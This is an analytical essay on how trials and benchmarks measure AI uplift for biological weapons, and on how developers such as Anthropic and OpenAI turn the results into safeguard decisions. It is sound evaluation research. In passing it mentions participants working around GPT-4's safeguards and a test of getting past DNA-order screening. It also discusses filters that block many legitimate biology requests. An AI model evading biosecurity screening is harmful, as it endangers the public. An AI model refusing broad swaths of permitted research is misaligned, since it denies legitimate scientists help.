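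In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the interviews showed that the usual methods are harder to apply to AI because models change quickly, people differ in how well they use them, and researchers can't fully isolate a study from the outside world. Paskov and colleagues describe some emerging solutions, such as shared libraries of standard tasks.

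### Studies that grade written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the study mentioned earlier, which tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. Of the 100 participants, 50 were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The other 50, whom OpenAI called students, had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

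Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. The adjustment divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, the threshold for each is 0.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI says the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Whether the study found a significant effect therefore depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI chose to make.

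OpenAI doubts that the usual statistical methods suit this purpose, because they guard mainly against false alarms rather than missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field. That makes sense for researchers who want to show that AI helps. But a stricter threshold also makes it easier to find "no significant effect", so that result is even weaker evidence of safety when a developer uses it to show that AI doesn't help.

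In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the two groups used different versions of it. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to work around its safeguards. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. People with GPT-4 also got higher marks for completeness, but OpenAI suggests that they may just have written more down. People who searched the internet did not always record every relevant detail they found.

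In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest concluded that the models of the time did not increase access to information about biological attacks. According to OpenAI, RAND's participants worked in teams and had much more time than OpenAI's, whose tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each on average. RAND also used a smaller sample and a different scoring method. OpenAI thinks these differences, together with its use of an unrestricted model, may explain why it was less confident than RAND that AI gave no help.

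Both of these early studies measured information and planning, so neither could show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

### A pilot study in a laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took a small step towards answering that in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology. Over about three days, participants tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model through ChatGPT.

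On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without it after two attempts, but it describes only two successes without AI, one on each attempt.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help. The researchers' observations may be more useful than the totals. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

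Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using a task that almost nobody can do without AI, because if most of the control group succeeds, the study can't detect much improvement. This works well if AI turns an almost impossible task into a fairly easy one. But if AI helps only modestly, nearly everyone in both groups will fail and the study may miss the effect, a problem the first large wet-lab trial had.

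### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.) reports the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices. The trial ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" meant someone new to laboratory work who might still know some biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to a group.

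The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The other 76, the control group, could use only the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including AI summaries in search results, and let them read online forums but not post questions. Four people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

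The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials but told participants only what to achieve. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

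The main endpoint was success at all three "core" tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Staff mixed samples from the two groups before testing them, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The researchers registered the trial before participants began and completed the detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group.

They did make some changes along the way. For example, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because they had given participants too little starting material. They also switched to a statistical test that works better with few successes. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

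| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's summary of the trial. The bottom row is the result mentioned earlier, four successes with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

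The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in keeping cells alive (P = 0.059), which the AI group also managed about six days earlier. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group kept their cells alive, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the people who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

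#### Two conclusions from the same data

The main result was not statistically significant, but only nine people completed all the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

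The main endpoint also depends heavily on whether the same people happen to succeed at several tasks. The AI group had more successes than the control group on two difficult tasks combined, assembling the DNA and producing the virus, but fewer people who completed all the core tasks. In the AI group, 12 people assembled the DNA, 14 produced the virus, and 4 completed all the core tasks. In the control group, the corresponding numbers were 14, 9, and 5.

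To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model allows for differences in participants' ability and assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

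For all three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, compared with an observed ratio of 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also accounts for how well people did on each task, and the AI group usually did better.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to reach the later ones. A separate analysis of each task found an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further.

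It is therefore also reasonable to conclude that AI probably helped modestly, but this conclusion relies on an analysis the researchers designed later and leaves out that the AI group did no better on the endpoint they had chosen in advance. A ratio of 1.4 can also make the effect sound larger than it is. Applied to the control group's 6.6% success rate on the core tasks, it would mean about three more successes per 100 people.

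### How many people a trial needs

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant effect if AI has an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they expected.

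A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ is the success rate without AI, and p₂ is the rate with it.
- z₁ depends on the significance threshold. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold when a test looks for differences in either direction.
- z₂ depends on the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The bracket is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762, and the squared difference is 0.0660² = 0.00436. The formula gives 2.80² × 0.1762 / 0.00436, or roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as the trial had.

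The next table applies the formula to other cases, with the same threshold and power.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (as the researchers assumed) | About 66 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (a doubling) | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times as many) | About 1,640 |

The trial tested only for an improvement, which reduces the number of participants needed to detect a doubling to about 250. With the stricter 0.5% threshold and a test for both improvement and harm, it would be about 540. A study of either size would be very expensive, because each participant spends up to 156 hours in a laboratory.

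Even if exactly twice as many people had succeeded with AI, ten compared with five, the result would not have been significant (P would have been about 0.14). With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.)

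Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by choosing an endpoint that more of them reach. More than half of the control group kept cells alive without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be harder, and many people had thought it would depend on tacit knowledge. A study with this endpoint would have more statistical power, but keeping cells alive is only one part of producing a virus. Active Site acknowledges the same tradeoff with individual tasks and steps, which are easier to measure but less directly related to completing the whole process.

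### Why computer tasks show more help

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in 2026, when they tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Overall, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

A likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that people can submit an AI's answer to a computer task with little or no change. On ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task, for example, people scored an average of 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. In the wet-lab trial, participants had to turn the AI's advice into physical work. Models also often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the trial's DNA task. People with AI requested materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. Newer AI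 can't explain the difference between the studies, because participants in both could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The novices gained nothing from AI on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, where they scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this reduced AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, a study can make AI look less helpful by supplying information that people would normally have to find. But this result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

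Some of the study's other results are also less certain than they appear. The ten non-scientists described earlier alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and most question sets had only two people per question. Still, a gain this large across so many tasks is good evidence that AI helped novices with this sort of work. Anthropic has also reported notable uplift in a trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

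### Overstating and understating the help

The wet-lab trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials. The researchers simplified some tasks and judged each one separately, so nobody had to combine the results into a complete project. The AI models had no safety filters, whereas members of the public would face whatever filters a product uses.

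A trial that supplies a laboratory overstates how many people would succeed, but it doesn't necessarily overstate how much AI helps. For example, 6.6% of participants might succeed without AI and 13.2% with it. If only one person in ten could obtain a laboratory outside the trial, the rates would fall to 0.66% and 1.32%. The difference would be a tenth as large, but AI would still double the chance of success. If AI also doubled the number of people who could obtain a laboratory, the rate with AI would be 2.64%, four times the rate without it, but the trial would show only a doubling.

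Other choices could have made AI look less helpful. Participants worked alone, weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, and had only eight weeks, while an attacker might have years. Four hours of training may also have been too little, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of the cells or equipment might have helped a model give better advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show physical techniques better than text does.

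In Hong and colleagues' study, participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that simply using AI more would not help people do better. But they didn't randomly assign people to heavy or light use, and participants who were struggling may have asked the AI more questions. A trial could test whether using AI better matters by giving one AI group much more training than another.

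The trial also tested particular models at a particular time. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The trial did not include specialised biology agents or tools that automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced AI. Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models and people's skill with them improve.

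## How a result becomes a decision

A developer that wants test results to determine its safeguards first needs a capability threshold, which describes in words an ability that would call for stronger protection. It then chooses indicators, which are test results with numerical cut-offs. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the indicators and any other evidence show that a model has reached the threshold.

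In 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. One indicator that a model had reached this threshold was a score on the Virology Capabilities Test at least as high as expert virologists' average of 22.1%. The phrase "significantly help" does not imply a score of 22.1%, so choosing that cut-off was a judgement.

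Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish a clear cut-off for any of their biological evaluations. Readers could see a score and a decision, but not what score would have changed the decision.

### How the same result can lead to different decisions

Two organisations can agree about how a model performed but disagree about what to do, because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose both think there is a 28% chance that a model is dangerous. An organisation that adds safeguards unless the chance is below 2% will add them, but one that adds them only if the chance is above 50% will not.

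Meta released its Code World Model openly after comparing it with three capable models that anyone could already download. It judged that the new model performed at or below their level and so was unlikely to add to the existing risk. Meta only had to show that the model was no more dangerous than the alternatives, not that it was harmless. Under this standard, though, every open release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If each new model is slightly more capable than the best one available, the total risk can grow a lot without any single release adding much.

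The choice of comparison can also change how much an AI appears to help. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 comparison used 2023 tools. Suppose a novice's chance of completing a difficult project is 1% with 2021 tools, 2% with 2023 tools, 4% with today's open models, and 5% with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance of success by 5, 2.5 or 1.25, depending on the comparison.

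Organisations may also have different threat models. A trial with novices won't reassure an organisation that worries mainly about trained scientists. Google DeepMind's threshold applies only if help for people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold depends on whether novices could create a known threat. If very few novices would try, a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about the two companies' cybersecurity thresholds.

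### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them. He describes Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as the first real test of that policy.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, stronger safeguards applied under the company's policy if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Most of the company's tests were therefore meant to rule out a capability rather than confirm it.

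#### The acquisition-planning trial

Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
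|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had two cut-offs for this multiple. At 2.8 or below, the risk would stay acceptable, and at 5 or above, the model would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was 2.53, below the lower cut-off, and every participant's work contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

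That was sensible with groups this small. The system card doesn't define the ± figures, but if they show the plausible range for each group's true average, the control group's could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Even if Opus 4's average was exactly 63%, the multiple could then be anything from about 1.7 to 5.3. The trial couldn't show with confidence which side of either cut-off the model was on.

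#### Five times 25%

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper cut-off, five times the control group's 25%, would be 125%, which is impossible if the highest score is 100%. Anthropic gave the scores as percentages but did not specify the maximum or publish the rubric.

The system card also expresses the upper cut-off as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, again without a definition. If this meant a simple difference, a model would have to add 80 percentage points to the control group's 25, for a total of 105%. Ho and Berg suggest another formula:

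raw uplift = (score with AI − control score) / score with AI

A fivefold increase always gives 0.8 under this formula, because (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. The two versions of the cut-off would be equivalent, so the formula probably explains the 0.8. Opus 4's raw uplift would be about 0.60, compared with 0.64 at the lower cut-off.

This doesn't explain the 125%. If scores stop at 100%, a control group that averages 25% limits the multiple to 4, so even a perfect model could not have reached the upper cut-off of 5. To make that possible, the control group would have had to average 20% or less.

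Anthropic attributes both cut-offs to its "threat analysis" but has not published the calculation. It says that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios, but that it adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for this one as a precaution. The fivefold figure may have come from estimates of real-world success, where a rise from 1% to 5% is possible. A multiple chosen for rare successes may not work for scores that start at 25%.

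The puzzle probably made no difference to the decision, since Opus 4's result was near the lower cut-off. But it prevents outsiders from judging whether either cut-off was reasonable.

#### The other indicators

The planning trial was one of several indicators for the lower threshold, and they did not all point the same way.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
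| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the cut-off |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | Complete success for at least one target | No complete success |

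Test scores informed Anthropic's choice of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did not determine it. Sonnet 4 received only the standard safeguards, although its scores on the two virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, were also too high to rule the capability out. Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation of any model in this middle range, but Anthropic emphasised that Sonnet 4 was below the level that would rule the capability in. Opus 4's planning result was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit.

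Anthropic also relied on evidence without a numerical cut-off. Deloitte's red-teamers found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for stronger protection because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests.

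The safeguards included filters that monitored requests and answers for a narrow class of dangerous information, and more than 100 security controls to help prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 required the safeguards, and it might remove or adjust them if further study showed the model was below the threshold. Introducing them early also gave Anthropic time to find faults in them before it was certain they were needed.

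Other developers had no comparable result to consider. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but pointed out that nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial.

### Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology. It treated GPT-5 the same way later that year, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. By April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as High and presenting its biological tests as evidence that the model had not reached the next level, "Critical".

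Anthropic now also has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2). The table summarises the published thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
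| OpenAI | High: meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that causes additional expected harm at severe scale | None published |

The lower thresholds are similar only in their wording. Anthropic said in April 2026 that CB-1 was too vaguely defined to judge with confidence whether a model had reached it.

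#### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That sounds close to the definition of CB-2 in the table, but Anthropic had changed the definition by then. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, significant help for an expert team is no longer enough, and a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

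Anthropic calls the revision a clarification. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it had already said that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, that this reading did not match the risks it cared about, and that it would probably change the wording. But the new definition is harder to meet, so a result that would have crossed the old threshold may not cross the new one. Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it, and then rewrote it. A California law penalises developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, but not for missing a standard that all companies share.

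Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but still added extra biology and chemistry filters to its public version, Claude Fable 5. HLTH (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its existing protections insufficient because well-resourced people might seek help with very risky research. As with Opus 4, the company acted before concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, agreed that the next version was unlikely to have reached CB-2. It criticised Anthropic for relying heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and found no sign that any third party had checked the biological and chemical assessment before release. The reviewers used only public evidence, so their agreement is not an independent test of the model.

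#### Comparing a model with its predecessors

In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It assessed that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison with Mythos 5 isn't enough to justify those protections, because the public version of Mythos 5 had stricter ones.

Comparing a model with earlier ones saves work but can hide a gradual increase in capability. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 when discussing its creative biology questions, which had no clear passing score. It treated a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety and warned that small changes could add up until a model crossed an important threshold unnoticed.

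Later scores show how this could happen. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, Opus 4 scored 0.45, Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.603. Each increase was less than 0.08, about the margin of error Anthropic gave for Opus 4. But the score rose by almost half over the whole series, although the scores are comparable only if the questions stayed the same. Comparing each model with a fixed reference as well as its predecessor would make such a trend easier to see.

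### Why biology has no shared test

A shared threshold requires a test that every company can run and outsiders can repeat. One candidate in cybersecurity is the 32-step simulated attack on a company network mentioned earlier. In ten attempts with the same token budget, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Claude Mythos Preview six times. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate is clearly above zero.

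They looked for an equivalent in biology and found no test that was unsaturated, was accepted by more than one organisation, and covered the whole process.

| Test | Still has room for higher scores | Validated outside one company | Covers the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's long questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's expert trials | Not applicable | Only partly | Yes, according to Anterola and colleagues |

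Other organisations can't replicate Anthropic's expert trials. The trials graded written plans, so even they did not measure whether anyone could carry out the whole process.

#### Three measures that diverge

Anterola and colleagues found that different types of test give different impressions of progress. Models score near the maximum on questions about information and planning. On tests of design and practical problem-solving, they score far above the expert average but are still improving. For example, Claude Mythos Preview outscored three-quarters of the human participants on a test of modelling and designing biological sequences.

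The trials meant to cover the whole process show much less benefit. In Anthropic's expert trials, which were separate from the acquisition-planning trial, the benefit from Opus 4.5 fell just below a twofold cut-off, and participants did worse with Opus 4.6.

One reason for the divergence is that someone has to complete every necessary stage. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage, assuming the person has completed the earlier ones:

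P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a project has three stages, with success rates of 30% for planning, 2% for laboratory work and 10% for producing enough material. The overall success rate is 0.06%. If AI raises the planning rate to 90%, the overall rate rises to 0.18%, still less than one in 500. A later model that raised the planning rate from 90% to 95% would make almost no difference, but one that raised the laboratory rate from 2% to 10% would multiply the overall rate by five.

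Anterola and colleagues conclude that gains in planning may matter little while the physical stages remain so difficult. The absolute increase in the example is indeed small, at 0.12 percentage points, but the chance of success still triples, which could matter if enough people make the attempt. A threshold based only on the overall multiple would count this as a large effect. To avoid that, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that would require the improvement to come from the most difficult stages.

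Multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage can underestimate the risk if a person has more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent ways each have a 10% chance of success, someone who can try both has a 19% chance of completing the stage (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true values. Researchers can check estimates of cybersecurity risk against records of actual attacks, but in biology the estimates for each stage have to come from expert judgement.

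Anterola and colleagues suggest asking experts for a range of estimates for each stage and combining them in many simulated scenarios. Stronger safeguards would apply if the chance of success increased by more than an agreed multiple, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios, so roughly a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the limit would be enough. They present this as a target because the estimates it needs don't yet exist. Even with those estimates, someone would have to choose the multiple and the percentile.

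### The cost of precaution

If better evidence is years away, a developer that waits for it may act too late. Extra safeguards are also reversible, since a developer such as Anthropic can loosen a filter, whereas Meta can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

However, much of the burden of precaution falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its new filters might sometimes block legitimate requests. The filters on Fable 5 cover much more, and HLTH reports that many requests about biology and chemistry go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, calls the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. The model's ability to complete a complex gene therapy task was one reason for concern, but it could also help people develop medicines.

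Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose ten out of a million biology requests are malicious, and a filter blocks nine of those ten and 2% of the rest. It would block about 20,000 legitimate requests, or more than 2,000 for each malicious one it blocked. That might be worthwhile if the nine requests could have contributed to a pandemic, but not if the same people could have got equivalent help elsewhere. The case for the filter is also weaker if it reacts mainly to alarming words, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* suggests many filters do, because it may block ordinary research and miss a concealed hazard.

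Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users without removing the protection. They can send a request to an older model instead of refusing it, so that the user gets some help. Offering approved users a less restricted version can also help some researchers, although Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. Students, independent scientists and small laboratories may find it harder to get approval than large institutions do.

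A temporary precaution can also last indefinitely if the developer has to prove that a model is safe before lifting the precaution. More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*. The large wet-lab trial, which included Opus 4, didn't settle the question because its results were compatible with both no benefit and a substantial one. A developer that has to rule out substantial help before removing safeguards could not use that result to justify removing them, but a developer that adds safeguards only after finding evidence of harm could cite the same result as a reason not to add any.

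## What a report must say for its result to be interpretable

Outsiders usually know an evaluation only through what the developer writes. Suppose a model report contains the line "The model scored 62% on a laboratory troubleshooting test", and a policymaker must use it to judge whether the model needs stronger safeguards. At least three accounts of what happened would fit that line.

Perhaps the developer tested the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, and counted refusals as wrong answers. The model refused 30 of the 100 questions and got 62 of the other 70 right, so it scored 62% overall but 89% on the questions it answered. Virologists averaged 40% on the whole test. A policymaker who thought 62% was a mediocre score would conclude that the model was too weak to worry about, and might not ask what would happen if someone got past the refusals.

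A developer might report that a model scored 62% on four-option questions with its safeguards off and maximum reasoning effort, and that biology undergraduates averaged 75%. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 62%, so this result is good evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A policymaker who took 62% for a pass might demand restrictions that the test doesn't justify.

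A third possibility is that the model answered in its own words and another AI graded the answers, passing 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. By the correction formula given earlier, a score of 62% would then mean the model was right only 34% of the time, since (0.62 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.34. A policymaker might conclude from the 62% that a novice could usually rely on the model's advice, even though about two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

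The model far outperforms experts, falls short of undergraduates, or gets most of its answers wrong, depending on which account is true. To show which one is, the developer would have to disclose the settings and safeguards, how it handled refusals, how it graded answers, and the human baseline.

### The STREAM criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a checklist of what developers should disclose about benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Its authors work at organisations including SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. Some apply only to tests graded by humans and others only to tests graded by AI.

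Three criteria concern the threat. Developers have to name the capability the test measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of attacker. They have to state which scores, if any, would show that a model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They also have to publish at least one example question with a sample answer, removing dangerous details if necessary, and say whether the example is typical. An example would let a reader of the 62% result see whether "troubleshooting" meant diagnosing a failed experiment or recalling a fact.

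Nine criteria deal with how the test was built and graded. Three of them apply to every test:

- the number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a longer test
- the answer format and scoring rule, with any change from the method that the test's designers recommend
- who wrote the answer key or rubric, and whether anyone checked it

If people graded the answers, the developer should report their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they graded, whether they knew which answers came from an AI, and how closely their grades agreed. If an AI did the grading, the developer should name the model, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or of another AI. This last item would reveal the lenient grader in the third account of the 62%.

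When reporting elicitation, developers have to identify the model version they tested and how it differs from the released one. They also have to list the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them, and describe the prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and limits on time or tokens. Readers can't assume that the version without safeguards was more capable. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also damage its abilities.

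To meet the three criteria on model performance, a report must give a suitable summary score, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and the results under other test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that both the average and the maximum score are usually informative, because a single dangerous answer can matter even if most answers are harmless. In one of its invented examples, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the evaluators count the best of five attempts.

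Five criteria concern the comparison. Three cover the details of the human baseline described earlier: who took part, how they scored, and the conditions they worked under. The other two apply when a test has no human baseline. The developer then has to explain why, perhaps because export controls made recruitment too difficult, and offer another reference point, such as the score of a more capable model or a score that a panel of experts considers worrying.

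The last five criteria cover interpretation:

- the developer's conclusion about capability and risk, and how much each piece of evidence contributed to it
- what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body
- how much performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the developer will release the model openly
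- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some past releases allowed only hours or days
- any notable disagreement or uncertainty about what the results mean

Much of this takes only a sentence or two. If the second account of the 62% were true, the developer could have written:

> We turned off safeguards and web search, set reasoning effort to maximum, and gave the model all 100 four-option questions five times. It refused none and averaged 62% (95% confidence interval 52–71%). Twenty biology undergraduates with internet access averaged 75%. Before the test, we told a government institute that a score below 75% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill.

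This doesn't meet every criterion, but a policymaker who read it would be unlikely to mistake the result for a warning.

#### What full marks would not show

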